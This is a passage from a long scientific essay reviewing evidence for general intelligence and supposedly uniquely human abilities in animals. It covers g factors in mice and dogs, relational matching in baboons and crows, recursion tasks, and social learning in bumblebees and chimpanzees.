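The best evidence comes from mice. Louis Matzel and his colleagues have tested them for two decades on five learning tasks. These include finding a hidden platform in a pool, learning which odour marks food and learning to fear a sound that comes before a shock. Scores correlated positively across all five tasks in several experiments, and the first factor explained 38–43% of the variance, according to Flaim and Blaisdell. In 2008 the group pooled data from 241 mice, and the first factor again explained 38%, far more than chance could produce in a sample of that size. They also found a smaller factor shared only by the spatial tasks, similar to the factors for verbal or spatial ability beneath g in human tests.

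Three other studies used a wider range of tasks. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks. These included reaching around a transparent barrier, telling numbers apart and getting food out of a puzzle. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues, 2024) tested 129 pet dogs of many breeds. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) tested wild Australian magpies, 36 of which completed all four tasks.

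These studies used different numbers of tests and different statistical methods, so the last column of the table gives the correlation that would produce the reported share if every pair of tests correlated equally.

| Species | Animals | Measures | Share explained by the first component or factor | Equivalent correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mice (Matzel's group) | Up to 241 | 5 | 38–43% | 0.23–0.29 |
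| Tamarins (Banerjee and colleagues) | 22 | 11 | About 13% of each task on average | 0.13 |
| Dogs (Bognár and colleagues) | 129 | 5 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Magpies (Blackburn and colleagues) | 36 | 4 | 41% | 0.22 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time (Flaim and Blaisdell) | 22 | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |

All of these are well below the average of 0.61 in Spearman's school data. The percentages for animals often look similar to human ones mainly because the test batteries are short.

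Banerjee and colleagues found a weak general factor in the tamarins. All 11 tasks had positive weights on it, but it explained only 29% of the variation in scores on the task most closely related to it and 6% on the task least related. They used each monkey's estimated general ability to predict which of two monkeys would do better on a task. These predictions were right 64.5% of the time, and only about 2% of 10,000 simulations that replaced the scores with random numbers did better.

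Bognár and colleagues modelled dogs' test scores using two abilities, solving problems alone and learning from a person's rewards, with a general factor above them. This model fitted better than one with two unrelated abilities or one with only the general factor, which they take as confirmation of the general factor. But with only two abilities, putting a general factor above them is mathematically the same as letting them correlate, and they did correlate, at 0.47. The data therefore rule out two independent abilities but can't show whether dogs have a general ability or two abilities that overlap.

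In the magpie study, five of the six correlations between task scores were positive, but all were weak and none was statistically significant. The first component reflected mainly the three physical tasks: learning which shade of a colour hid food, remembering where food was and choosing the larger amount. The social task, in which a bird watched a person hide cheese and then had to find it, loaded mostly on a second component. Blackburn and colleagues conclude that a single general factor does not explain these birds' scores, but with only one social task they can't tell whether it stood apart because it was social. In an earlier study of the same population, which used four physical tasks and no social one, the first component explained 64.6% of the variance.

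The evidence for a general factor is weaker in other species. In song sparrows, the first factor did not include all the tasks. In chimpanzees, Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) found two groups of abilities, one for keeping track of where things are and another that combined quantities, causes and communication. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 chimpanzees a similar set of tests, extracted a general component and estimated that genes accounted for about half of the variation in it. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Hopkins's team looked for a general component from the start, while Herrmann's compared different ways of grouping the tasks.

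The clearest negative result comes from cleaner fish, which live on coral reefs and eat parasites off larger fish. Mélisande Aellen and colleagues (2022) gave wild-caught fish several tasks unlike anything they do on a reef and found no g. If this holds up, positive correlations don't automatically result from having a brain or from some animals being healthier than others, which would make the positive results in mammals more interesting. But unreliable tests would also fail to show correlations, so the study needs to be repeated with a measure of how consistently each fish performs.

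### The average correlation

*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) collected 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that average, scores on one test account for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence.

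They also argue that principal component analysis and similar methods can give spurious results when researchers apply them incorrectly. The formula for the first component shows how this can happen. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.185, the first component explains 35% of the variance in a battery of five tests and 39% in a battery of four. Many published percentages for g are similar, so those percentages and the low average correlation are largely the same finding.

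Researchers often call a factor g if all tasks have positive weights on it and it explains more than 30% of the variance, according to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*. The first component of any three tests explains at least 33% of the variance, even if the tests are unrelated, so three tests always meet the second condition. With four tests, an average correlation of 0.07 is enough. Poirier and colleagues recommend statistical models that estimate each correlation directly. If researchers know which animals are related, these models can also separate genetic correlations from those that arise in an animal's lifetime, a difference that a single factor score can hide.

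The true correlations could be higher than 0.185, because measured correlations are weaker when animals score inconsistently on the same test. If two tests each have a repeatability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.37 will appear as 0.185. Bognár and colleagues had to drop two of their seven tasks, following a pointing hand and paying attention, because dogs' scores on them were not repeatable. The dogs' general factor had a repeatability of 0.91 over six months, but this fell to 0.28 after more than two and a half years, perhaps because many of the dogs were old and aged at different rates. Song sparrows' scores were also inconsistent from year to year, which may be why they showed no clear general factor.

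Most studies are also far too small to reliably detect correlations of this size. A study needs about 230 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.185, and with 22 animals the chance is about 13%. The lack of significant correlations among 36 magpies is therefore weak evidence that the scores are uncorrelated, but low statistical power also makes positive results from small samples weak evidence.

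Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues, in *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, show how common this problem is. They estimated how often the studies behind 28 published meta-analyses, including Poirier's, would detect an effect of the average size. This probability, called statistical power, averaged 17%, while researchers usually want at least 80%. It fell to 9% after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results. At that level of power, a statistically significant result overstates the true effect nearly eightfold on average.

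Combining studies helped less than one might hope. The meta-analyses had an average power of 82% before the correction and 45% after it, and 18 of the 31 significant averages stopped being significant. Many of the 28 papers are about other subjects, such as how stress or diet affects learning in rats and mice, so these figures don't show how far 0.185 is from the truth. They do suggest that a single study of 20 or 30 animals is weak evidence.

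### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Even a strong positive manifold could come from something other than intelligence. A hungry animal tries harder at every task rewarded with food. A bold one approaches every new object sooner, and an old or sick one is slower at everything. Flaim and Blaisdell kept their pigeons at 80% of their normal weight and tested them all on the same screen for the same reward. They acknowledge that shared motivation and the shared need to peck could explain similarities across tasks.

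Some studies have checked whether differences such as hunger explain the correlations. Blackburn and colleagues recorded each magpie's weight, how much time it spent looking for food, how efficiently it fed and how long it took to approach the apparatus, and none of these predicted its scores. Matzel's work with mice is more convincing because the tasks use different motives. Hunger alone probably doesn't explain why a mouse learns quickly both to find food and to get out of cold water.

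The results for dogs are harder to interpret. The general factor correlated at 0.47 with how active a dog was in an unfamiliar room and at 0.46 with its preference for a new object. Bognár and colleagues count this as support for interpreting the factor as general intelligence, since curious people also tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. But the same correlations would appear if the factor partly measured willingness to take part. Dogs that did well also had more training, according to their owners, so some of them may have learned how to behave in a test. On the other hand, 59 of the dogs later learned which of two locations held food, and those with higher general scores needed fewer trials. Age did not account for the general factor, which explained 30% of the variance before the researchers removed the effect of age and 28% after.

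A battery can also measure the same ability several times under different names. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, notes the criticism that one mechanism, such as associative learning, could explain performance on every task in a battery. Remembering where food is, learning which colour hides it and learning that the colours have changed all involve associating a cue with a reward.

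In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, every task required pheasants to learn either which of two colours was rewarded or that the rewarded colour had switched. One factor explained 36% of the variation, and age, sex, body condition and earlier experience did not account for it. That is about the same share as in batteries that researchers describe as covering several kinds of ability. A share of 36% could therefore reflect one narrow skill, so researchers who want to claim generality have to show that their tasks are different.

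Surprisingly, the pheasants' scores on these similar tasks were often only weakly correlated. Three of the six correlations in one set of comparisons were not significant. If scores on two colour problems barely correlate, we can't expect a strong correlation between scores on a colour problem and a maze, even if both are meant to measure intelligence.

Changing one ability and looking for effects on the others is a better way to find a cause. In 2010 Matzel's group trained mice in two mazes that shared the same visual landmarks, so the mice had to keep track of which maze they were in and where they had already been. They later did better across the learning battery than mice without this training. The result suggests that working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, contributes to many kinds of learning in mice. It would also fit Thomson's account if working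 memory is one of the processes that many tests share.

### Comparisons between species

Researchers can also compute a factor across species instead of across individuals. This factor is often written G, and a positive G means that species that do well on one measure tend to do well on others. G could be positive even if the individuals within each species showed no g.

Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland published the best-known example in 2011. They searched the scientific literature for reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving other members of the group. They corrected for how much each species had been studied, since more observation produces more reports of every behaviour. One component explained more than 65% of the variance, as it would if each pair of the five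 measures correlated at about 0.56. Species with high scores had larger brains and did better in laboratory tests of learning. Great apes, macaques, baboons and capuchin monkeys scored highest. Because these groups are not each other's closest relatives, the researchers concluded that high general intelligence had evolved at least four times.

Test scores correlate more strongly across species than across individuals, partly because species differ more and partly because averaging over many animals removes much of the noise that weakens individual correlations. Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson (2006) combined laboratory results for 24 genera of primates, and 85% of the time their general ranking correctly predicted which of two genera would do better. As Banerjee and colleagues point out, this is well above the 64.5% they found for individual tamarins, although many of the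 tasks were similar.

Three of Reader's five measures (using tools, extracting hidden food and inventing new ways to feed) depend on having good hands and a diet that rewards them. Species with both could score high on these measures without being better learners in general. The link with laboratory learning counts only partly against this explanation, because many laboratory tasks also require a primate to handle objects.

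Federica Amici and colleagues (2012) used tests of individual animals instead of reports. They analysed results from 17 tasks given to four species of great ape and three of monkey, covering memory, inhibition, tracking hidden objects that move and understanding that pulling a support brings the food on it. Differences between species across all tasks accounted for 17% of the variance, differences specific to one of the four areas accounted for another 17%, and differences between individuals accounted for very little. They concluded that primate minds are at least partly modular, with abilities that can evolve separately. Their results are also consistent with a general difference between species, but not one that dominates as in Reader's data. Neither 17% estimate can be very precise, because the study covered only seven species.

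Some researchers object to ranking species at all. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes a review of 40 years of research which argues that comparative psychologists overvalue human-like abilities and wrongly assume that skills cluster in animals as they do in people. A set of tasks that people would do well on tends to put our nearest relatives at the top, while one based on the life of a bird that stores thousands of seeds would probably give a different order.

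### Macphail's hypothesis

In his 1982 book *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates*, the psychologist Euan Macphail went further and proposed that vertebrates other than people do not differ in intelligence at all. In his view, a goldfish, a pigeon and a chimpanzee differ in their senses, bodies and motives but not in their capacity to learn, while people differ from other animals in kind because they have language. His proposal agrees with some of the arguments in the previous section that general learning ability is very common.

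Macphail treated this as an unproven assumption, to be kept until someone found a difference that only intelligence could explain. A fish may fail at something a rat can do because it couldn't see the signals well, wasn't hungry enough or had no good way to respond. Psychologists call these contextual variables. Experiments on reversal learning, in which the experimenter keeps swapping the rewarded choice, show why he took them seriously. In early experiments, rats got better and better at switching while goldfish did not, but later researchers changed the procedure and found improvement in fish.

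There is no end to the contextual variables that a defender of the hypothesis can name. One remedy is to vary the suspected factor over a wide range, for example by testing the fish at several levels of hunger and with several sizes of reward. If the fish fails at every level of hunger, hunger is probably not the explanation. But this deals with only one variable at a time, and few experimenters have the patience to test them all. Michael Colombo and Damian Scarf still defended the hypothesis in 2020, nearly forty years after Macphail proposed it.

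The cross-species factor is probably the strongest evidence against Macphail. A contextual variable might explain why lemurs do badly on one task, but it's less likely that unrelated variables would handicap the same species on many different tasks. A 2014 experiment by Evan MacLean and colleagues also counts against Macphail. They tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks that required them to hold back an obvious but wrong response, such as reaching straight for food behind a transparent wall. Species with larger brains did better. But in 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens, whose brains are tiny compared with a chimpanzee's, did as well as great apes on one of these tasks. Animals also differ in how much experience they have with transparent objects, which is the kind of contextual variable Macphail had in mind.

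### Neuron counts

Brain size might be a poor measure because brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found a way to count neurons. They dissolve brain tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons and count those in small samples.

Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. In primates, brain weight grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel calculated from the primate pattern that a brain of 1.5 kilograms, about the weight of a human one, should have 93 billion neurons. Counts from four men's brains averaged 86 billion, so she called the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain".

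These counts support the view that people differ from other primates in degree, at least in their number of neurons. They give less support to the idea that someone could scale a mouse up to human intelligence, because a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. This limit applied to evolution but wouldn't apply to an engineer building an artificial mouse.

The counts also help to interpret the elephant's brain, which is about three times as heavy as ours. It has about 257 billion neurons, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Its cerebral cortex, which is more closely involved in reasoning, has about 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in people. But another group estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human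 number. If that estimate is right, the number of neurons in the cortex doesn't by itself explain what people can do.

Two brains with the same number of neurons can also differ in how the neurons connect and what they have learned. A scaled-up primate brain could support a kind of learning that smaller ones cannot, just as some programs run only on a computer with enough memory. So Herculano-Houzel's finding removes the supposed oddity of the human brain as a reason for believing in a difference in kind, but it doesn't rule out such a difference.

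### What would show a real general ability

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this research in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). They accepted that the results for rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, by which they meant reasoning and flexible behaviour and not only a statistical factor. But they said that researchers needed to validate the factor before interpreting it in this way, particularly in primates. Their case amounts to three requirements:

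- The battery should contain reliable tasks from clearly different areas, so that the factor can't come from one ability measured several times.
- Researchers should rule out other sources of correlation, such as motivation, personality, health, or a need to hold back the same impulse in every task.
- The factor should predict things outside the battery that general intelligence ought to affect, such as reasoning, solving new problems and the flexible use of what an animal knows. It should also be related to working memory and to features of the brain.

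Studies of mice come closest to meeting all three. The general factor in mice is related to working memory, and in 2012 Christopher Wass and colleagues in Matzel's group reported that it also predicts performance on simple reasoning tasks. In one task, mice first learned which objects went together. They then saw an unfamiliar object and had to infer its partner by ruling out the objects they knew. No study of birds or primates has yet combined a broad, reliable battery with a large sample and outside tests of this kind.

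Several replies appeared with the review. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, objected to how Burkart and colleagues used g and G, what they meant by general intelligence, and the ranking of species by cognitive ability. David Shuker and colleagues argued that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait of an animal, so we learn little about how minds work or evolve by finding it. Franck Ramus thought there was no evolutionary puzzle, because positive correlations will emerge whenever tests share some processes and some influences affect the whole brain.

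These objections are correct about the correlations but weaker against the third requirement. If a mouse's score on five learning tasks predicts how well it reasons in a sixth situation, and if training its working memory improves its learning on other tasks, there is more to explain than the correlations. It is still unclear whether the explanation is one ability, a few shared ones or simply a healthier nervous system.

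Banerjee and colleagues make a related distinction between how a mind is organised and how individuals differ. Animals whose brains consist entirely of specialised parts could still show a general factor, because some property of all their neurons, such as how fast they conduct signals, varies from one animal to another. Similarly, if some pocket calculators had weaker batteries than others, they would do badly at addition, division and square roots alike. One factor would then explain most of the differences between the calculators, even though none of them could learn to play chess.

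For this reason, a g in mice shows only that mice which are quick to learn some things are usually quick to learn certain others, not that mice can learn any task. It also can't show where a mouse's ability to learn stops, because researchers build batteries out of tasks on which individuals differ. Bognár and colleagues, for example, discarded measures on which more than half of the dogs got the same value. They were right to do so, because a test that nearly every dog fails can't be used to tell which dogs are better, but that is the kind of test that could reveal a limit to what dogs can learn.

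## Experiments on abilities claimed to be uniquely human

Test batteries leave out tasks that nearly every animal fails, and some researchers concentrate on those tasks. They choose an ability that people have and animals seem to lack, such as reasoning by analogy or preparing for tomorrow, and look for it in an animal.

### Darwin's claim and a reply to it

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that people's minds differ from those of other animals in degree and not in kind. But he also called the difference "enormous", in a passage that the psychologist Derek Penn quotes in the slides for *why are we so odd?!* (2011).

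Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that Darwin was right about evolution but wrong about the mind. They accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as one stone being bigger than another, but think that only people reason about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse by comparing the roles these things play, even though the animals look different and so do their homes. Penn and colleagues think that this capacity underlies much else that people do, including using language and maps, explaining events by hidden causes, and understanding other minds.

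If Darwin was right, weaker forms of each human ability should appear in some animals, and the animals' performance should decline gradually as tasks get harder. If Penn and colleagues are right, animals should succeed when a visible cue or a trained habit is enough to solve the task, and fail when an experimenter removes that option. Learning what "same" means in one task should also help them little in another. Both views are consistent with success while the cue is present, so whether an experiment controlled for such cues matters more than whether the animal succeeded.

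### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and a committee of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions they did not know the answers to, and Hans nearly always got them wrong. Hans also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people moved their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw this. Hans's owner did not know that he was giving a signal.

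Because of Hans, experimenters now try to keep anyone who knows the answer out of the animal's sight. Many also follow Morgan's canon, a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under this rule, they don't explain behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would explain it. The lower process is usually associative learning, in which the animal links a cue or an action with a reward. Morgan later added that the rule allows the higher explanation if there is separate evidence that the animal has the higher process.

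The canon assigns the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence about animals. It can also lead researchers to underestimate them. Gibbons were once thought to be bad at pulling in food with strings. The strings lay flat on the floor, and gibbons struggled to pick them up because their long, hooked fingers are suited to swinging from branches. When Benjamin Beck raised the strings in 1967, gibbons did well. Such mistakes can last a long time, because researchers are less keen to repeat a failure than to check a surprising success. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to see human-like traits in animals.

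### Matching one relation to another

The standard test of relations between relations is a matching task. The animal sees a pair of identical items, AA, and has to choose another pair of identical items, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If it sees a mixed pair, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. None of the items in the first pair appears among the choices, so the animal can't succeed by looking for the same item again.

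Chimpanzees with language training were the first animals to pass the relational matching test. Three orangutans and a gorilla later passed without any training in symbols, as Penn and colleagues acknowledge. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues, 2011) reported the first success by a monkey from the Americas. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues tested two hooded crows that had learned only to match pictures by colour, shape or number. The crows passed the relational test without further training.

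Penn and colleagues object that an animal can pass without comparing relations, by picking the choice that looks about as varied as the sample. Edward Wasserman and his colleagues measure variety by entropy, which for n different icons is log₂ n bits. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and identical icons have 0 bits, however many there are. If baboons rely on variety, reducing the display from sixteen icons to two should lower their accuracy only when the icons differ, because 1 bit is harder than 4 bits to distinguish from 0.

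Joël Fagot and colleagues tried this in 2001 with two baboons and two people. The baboons' accuracy fell to chance when the icons differed but held steady when the icons were the same. The people's results hardly changed. This is good evidence about how those two baboons solved the task, but some baboons can do more. In 2011 Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that 6 of 29 baboons had learned to match pairs of shapes after long training.

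Even when tested with pairs of shapes, an animal could be judging variety, because a mixed pair still looks more varied than an identical one. This also applies to the crows. A better control would use a relation that the animal cannot see, such as a padlock is to a key as a tin is to a tin opener. A chimpanzee called Sarah reportedly solved such problems in 1981, but nobody has replicated the result, and she already knew many of the objects well. Later researchers retested her on analogies between geometric figures and found that she was counting how many features had changed, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading.

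Researchers can also check whether an animal can apply an idea of sameness to new material. Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair taught baboons to tell identical objects from different ones, and separately to sort objects into food and not food. They then asked the baboons to treat any two foods as "same". The baboons eventually reached 80% correct with new pairs, but they needed an average of 14,576 more trials to do so. An animal with a general concept of sameness should have needed far fewer.

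*Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* points out that long training is a weakness of the whole method. It recommends spatial mapping, in which an animal has to find the place in one layout that corresponds to a place in another. Valerie Kuhlmeier and Sarah Boysen had already tried something similar with seven chimpanzees, which watched an experimenter hide a tiny can of soda in a scale model and then looked for a real can in the full-sized space. Six did better than chance, but only two did when the hiding places all looked alike and differed only in position. The four positions never changed, so those two could have memorised which spot in the model went with which spot in the full-sized space. Moving the hiding places before every trial would rule this out.

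Sometimes a control experiment counts against the simpler explanation. Olga Lazareva and colleagues taught eight hooded crows to choose card A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then gave them many extra rewards for choosing D over E. If only past rewards mattered, the crows should have preferred D to B. For one group, the circles under the cards shrank steadily from A to E, and these crows chose B over D. Crows whose circles were all the same size chose at random or preferred D. Penn and colleagues accept that past rewards can't explain this, but reply that arranging things in a mental row is not the same as understanding the logic of "bigger than". That may be true, but a claim about human uniqueness becomes hard to test if its supporters define the ability more narrowly each time an animal succeeds.

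*Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization* (Reboul, Claidière and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from an experiment in which 23 baboons had to match coloured shapes. A bar above the picture meant they should match its shape, and four small pentagons around it meant they should match its colour. The researchers began with two colours and two shapes and added one of each at every stage. A baboon that understood the signals should have matched new colours and shapes correctly straight away.

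Fifteen baboons passed the first stage, six passed the fourth and one passed the eighth. They seem to have memorised the answers and otherwise picked whatever was new. When the right answer was familiar but the wrong one included something new, they scored 28% on colour and 32% on shape, where guessing would give 50%. They also failed two easier versions of the task. But in a fourth experiment, the baboons learned new material faster if the rule stayed the same than if it was reversed, so they had retained more than a list of answers.

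Reboul and colleagues can't say whether more training would have helped. Wasserman (2008) had raised this possibility in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, his reply to Penn and colleagues. He argued that nobody knows which early experiences lead children to think about relations, and that giving animals the same experiences might bring out more of this kind of thinking.

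### Nested sequences

In the sentence "The mouse the cat chased ran", one clause sits inside another. Placing a structure inside another of the same kind is called recursion, and some linguists think it is what separates human language from animal communication.

*Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues, 2020) tested recursion with brackets on a touchscreen. The three pairs of brackets are written here as A a, B b and C c, with a capital for each opening bracket. People and monkeys learned to touch four brackets in the order C A a c, and another four in the order C B b c. Then they saw A, a, B and b together for the first time and got a reward whatever order they chose.

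Four brackets have 24 possible orders. Two are nested (A B b a and B A a b), two are crossed (A B a b and B A b a), and two put the pairs side by side. Someone choosing at random would produce each type 8% of the time. An animal that had learned only that opening brackets come early would produce nested and crossed orders equally often, so the most important comparison is between these two. Liao, Brecht and colleagues later gave the same test to two carrion crows in *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022).

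| Group | Test trials | Nested | Crossed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. adults | 240 | 93% | 7% or less |
| Tsimane' adults (Bolivia) | 251 | 63% | 22% |
| U.S. children aged 3 to 5 | 500 | 43% | 17% |
| Three monkeys, at first | 180 | 26% | 28% |
| Three monkeys, after more training | 200 | 25% | 10% |
| Two crows | 212 | 38% | 18% |

The monkeys showed no preference for nesting until they had learned two more lists. They then crossed the pairs much less often, but nested them no more often than before. One of the three mostly put the pairs side by side. The crows preferred nested orders from the start and did about as well as the children.

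Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot have a simpler explanation. The closing brackets had a border and never came first in training, so the animals could learn to leave bordered symbols until later. They could also learn that each opening bracket leads to its partner. A crow with these two habits produces a nested sequence by touching A, then B, then B's partner b, and finally a, the only symbol left. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, also favour this account.

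In Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*, Diana Liao replied that if the birds had learned only that opening brackets come first, they would have crossed the pairs as often as they nested them. Her argument rules out that habit as the sole explanation, but not that habit combined with a second one.

Liao and colleagues' test with three pairs of brackets is harder to pass by habit. The crows nested the brackets in 43% of trials. Only six of the 720 possible orders are nested, so chance is under 1%. But a crow with the two habits would touch the three opening brackets, then the partner of the last one, and would have to guess only the order of the final two, so it would produce a nested order half the time. The crows did no better than that, so a better test is how often their only mistake was in the order of the last two brackets.

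Ferrigno and colleagues also tried new brackets that the monkeys had never seen. One of the three monkeys clearly preferred nesting, by 34 trials to 16. It can't have learned beforehand which of the new brackets went together, but matching brackets look alike, so it could have succeeded by touching whichever bracket resembled the last one. The experiment needs repeating without borders and with matching brackets that don't resemble each other.

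A more demanding control is to test sequences longer than any in training. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, did this with human adults, who learned both the nested and the crossed pattern and found the crossed one easier. Liao and colleagues' crows had practised on lists of three pairs before their test with three pairs, so they haven't been tested this way yet.

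Rey thinks that associative learning probably explains how people handle such sequences too. If he is right, the bracket task can't show a difference in kind between people and crows. Experience also affects how people do on the task. U.S. adults have seen brackets all their lives, and they nested them far more often than the Tsimane' adults, who had no formal schooling in reading or mathematics.

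Lind and Jon-And think the real difference is in memory for order. In their model, each thing an animal sees or hears leaves a trace that fades within seconds or minutes, and the animal has no exact record of the sequence. Their example is zebra finches that had learned to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. The researchers who trained them wondered if the birds had learned that a sequence must begin and end with the same sound. If so, the finches should have responded to ABBA, but they mostly ignored it. The model predicts this because the last three sounds, BBA, were a pattern the birds had learned to ignore.

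An exact memory for order may not be worth having for most animals. An animal that distinguishes ten stimuli has ten situations to learn about, but a thousand if it remembers the exact order of the last three. Lind and Jon-And suggest that this extra learning kept other animals from evolving language. On their account, people and animals could still differ sharply, but in memory rather than in reasoning about relations.

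*Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* reports nested patterns in orangutan calls. This is interesting because nobody trained the orangutans to produce them. But the patterns don't show that the orangutans could nest new sounds in the same way.

### Planning for later

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box with a stone tool. They then took the box away and, fifteen minutes before returning it, offered the birds a tray with the tool and several useless objects on it. The ravens picked the tool about four times in five. In a similar test they picked a token that they could later swap for food, even when they had to wait 17 hours to swap it.

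Critics replied that the tool, unlike the useless objects, had already earned the ravens food many times, so a raven might take it simply because it had come to like the tool. Lind and Jon-And describe this process in gulls that tear open bags of crisps. The bag comes before the food so often that the gull starts to find the bag itself rewarding, and will then learn new behaviour just to find another one. They report that computer models with this kind of learning also reproduce results from planning experiments.

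Experimenters can rule this out by making several tools equally valuable, so that only the coming task determines which one is right. Markus Boeckle and colleagues did something close to this in 2020 with New Caledonian crows. A crow saw one of two devices with food in it, chose from five objects five minutes later, and could use the device ten minutes after that. The crows chose the right tool for each device and ignored tools that had been useful before, which a general liking for tools can't explain. They might still have learned to link the sight of each device with one tool, so a stronger test would use a device that is new to the bird but works on a principle it knows.

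### Apes, children and ravens on the same tests

Most of these experiments test one ability in a few animals. But in 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes the set as 16 tasks in two parts. The physical part covers space, quantities and causes, and the social part covers learning from others, communication and understanding what others want or see.

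On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got 74% right and the apes about half that. The children's advantage over the chimpanzees was therefore specific to the social tasks. Herrmann's team argued that people have special skills for learning from others, which appear early and later let them acquire other people's knowledge. Michael Tomasello, who took part in the study, and Hannes Rakoczy have made a stronger claim. They suggested that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would not think very differently from an ape. Penn and colleagues quote this claim and dispute it.

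The social gap might exist because the experimenters were human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to read the gestures of another species. Comparing apes raised in close contact with people to other apes would show how much this matters. The equal physical scores also need careful interpretation, because children of that age still have most of their development ahead of them.

Simone Pika and colleagues adapted the tasks for ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). They tested eight hand-raised birds repeatedly during their first year and a half. The ravens had most of their skills by four months of age, and they performed very similarly to adult apes on the tasks about quantities, causes and social skills. They did worse on spatial tasks.

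This result, like ravens' earlier success at holding back a wrong response, is evidence against the idea that such skills require a large brain or a primate one. But eight birds that had grown up with people may not be typical ravens, and similar scores don't show that ravens and apes solve the tasks in the same way. Lemurs have also scored close to apes on many of the tasks. Lemurs, ravens and apes may be that similar, or many kinds of animal may be able to solve most of the tasks, in which case a harder set would separate them.

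### Learning what nobody invents alone

People's knowledge builds up over generations until no one could rediscover it alone. Some researchers have argued that this never happens in other animals because each animal can learn only what it could have worked out for itself. On this view, a skill spreads through a group of chimpanzees when those that have it draw the others' attention to the right objects, and each of the others then reinvents it. Testing this requires a control group with no demonstrator, to show what the animals would invent on their own. Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 included such a group.

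Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes without a demonstrator, two for 36 hours in total and one for 72, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily putting a reward under the blue tab. But five of 15 untrained bees paired with trained demonstrators learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the blue tab.

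Bridges and colleagues themselves offer a simpler explanation. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in one continuous movement. All five bees that learned had watched a squeezer, and none of the five paired with a demonstrator that pushed the tabs separately learned. Squeezing brings the unrewarded step much closer to the sugar. An observer following right behind a squeezer would also have made the same movement without needing to imitate it.

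The sample is too small to be sure that technique mattered, since all five learners would have been in the ten squeezing pairs by chance about one time in twelve. The researchers also chose only keen foragers as observers, whereas the control colonies included every bee that turned up. A tighter control would put equally keen bees with boxes whose tabs move by themselves. If those bees also learned, that would show the moving tabs are enough without another bee.

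van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and let the drawer close. No chimpanzee managed this in three months, nor apparently in the eight months after that, when caretakers found no balls inside the machines. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill.

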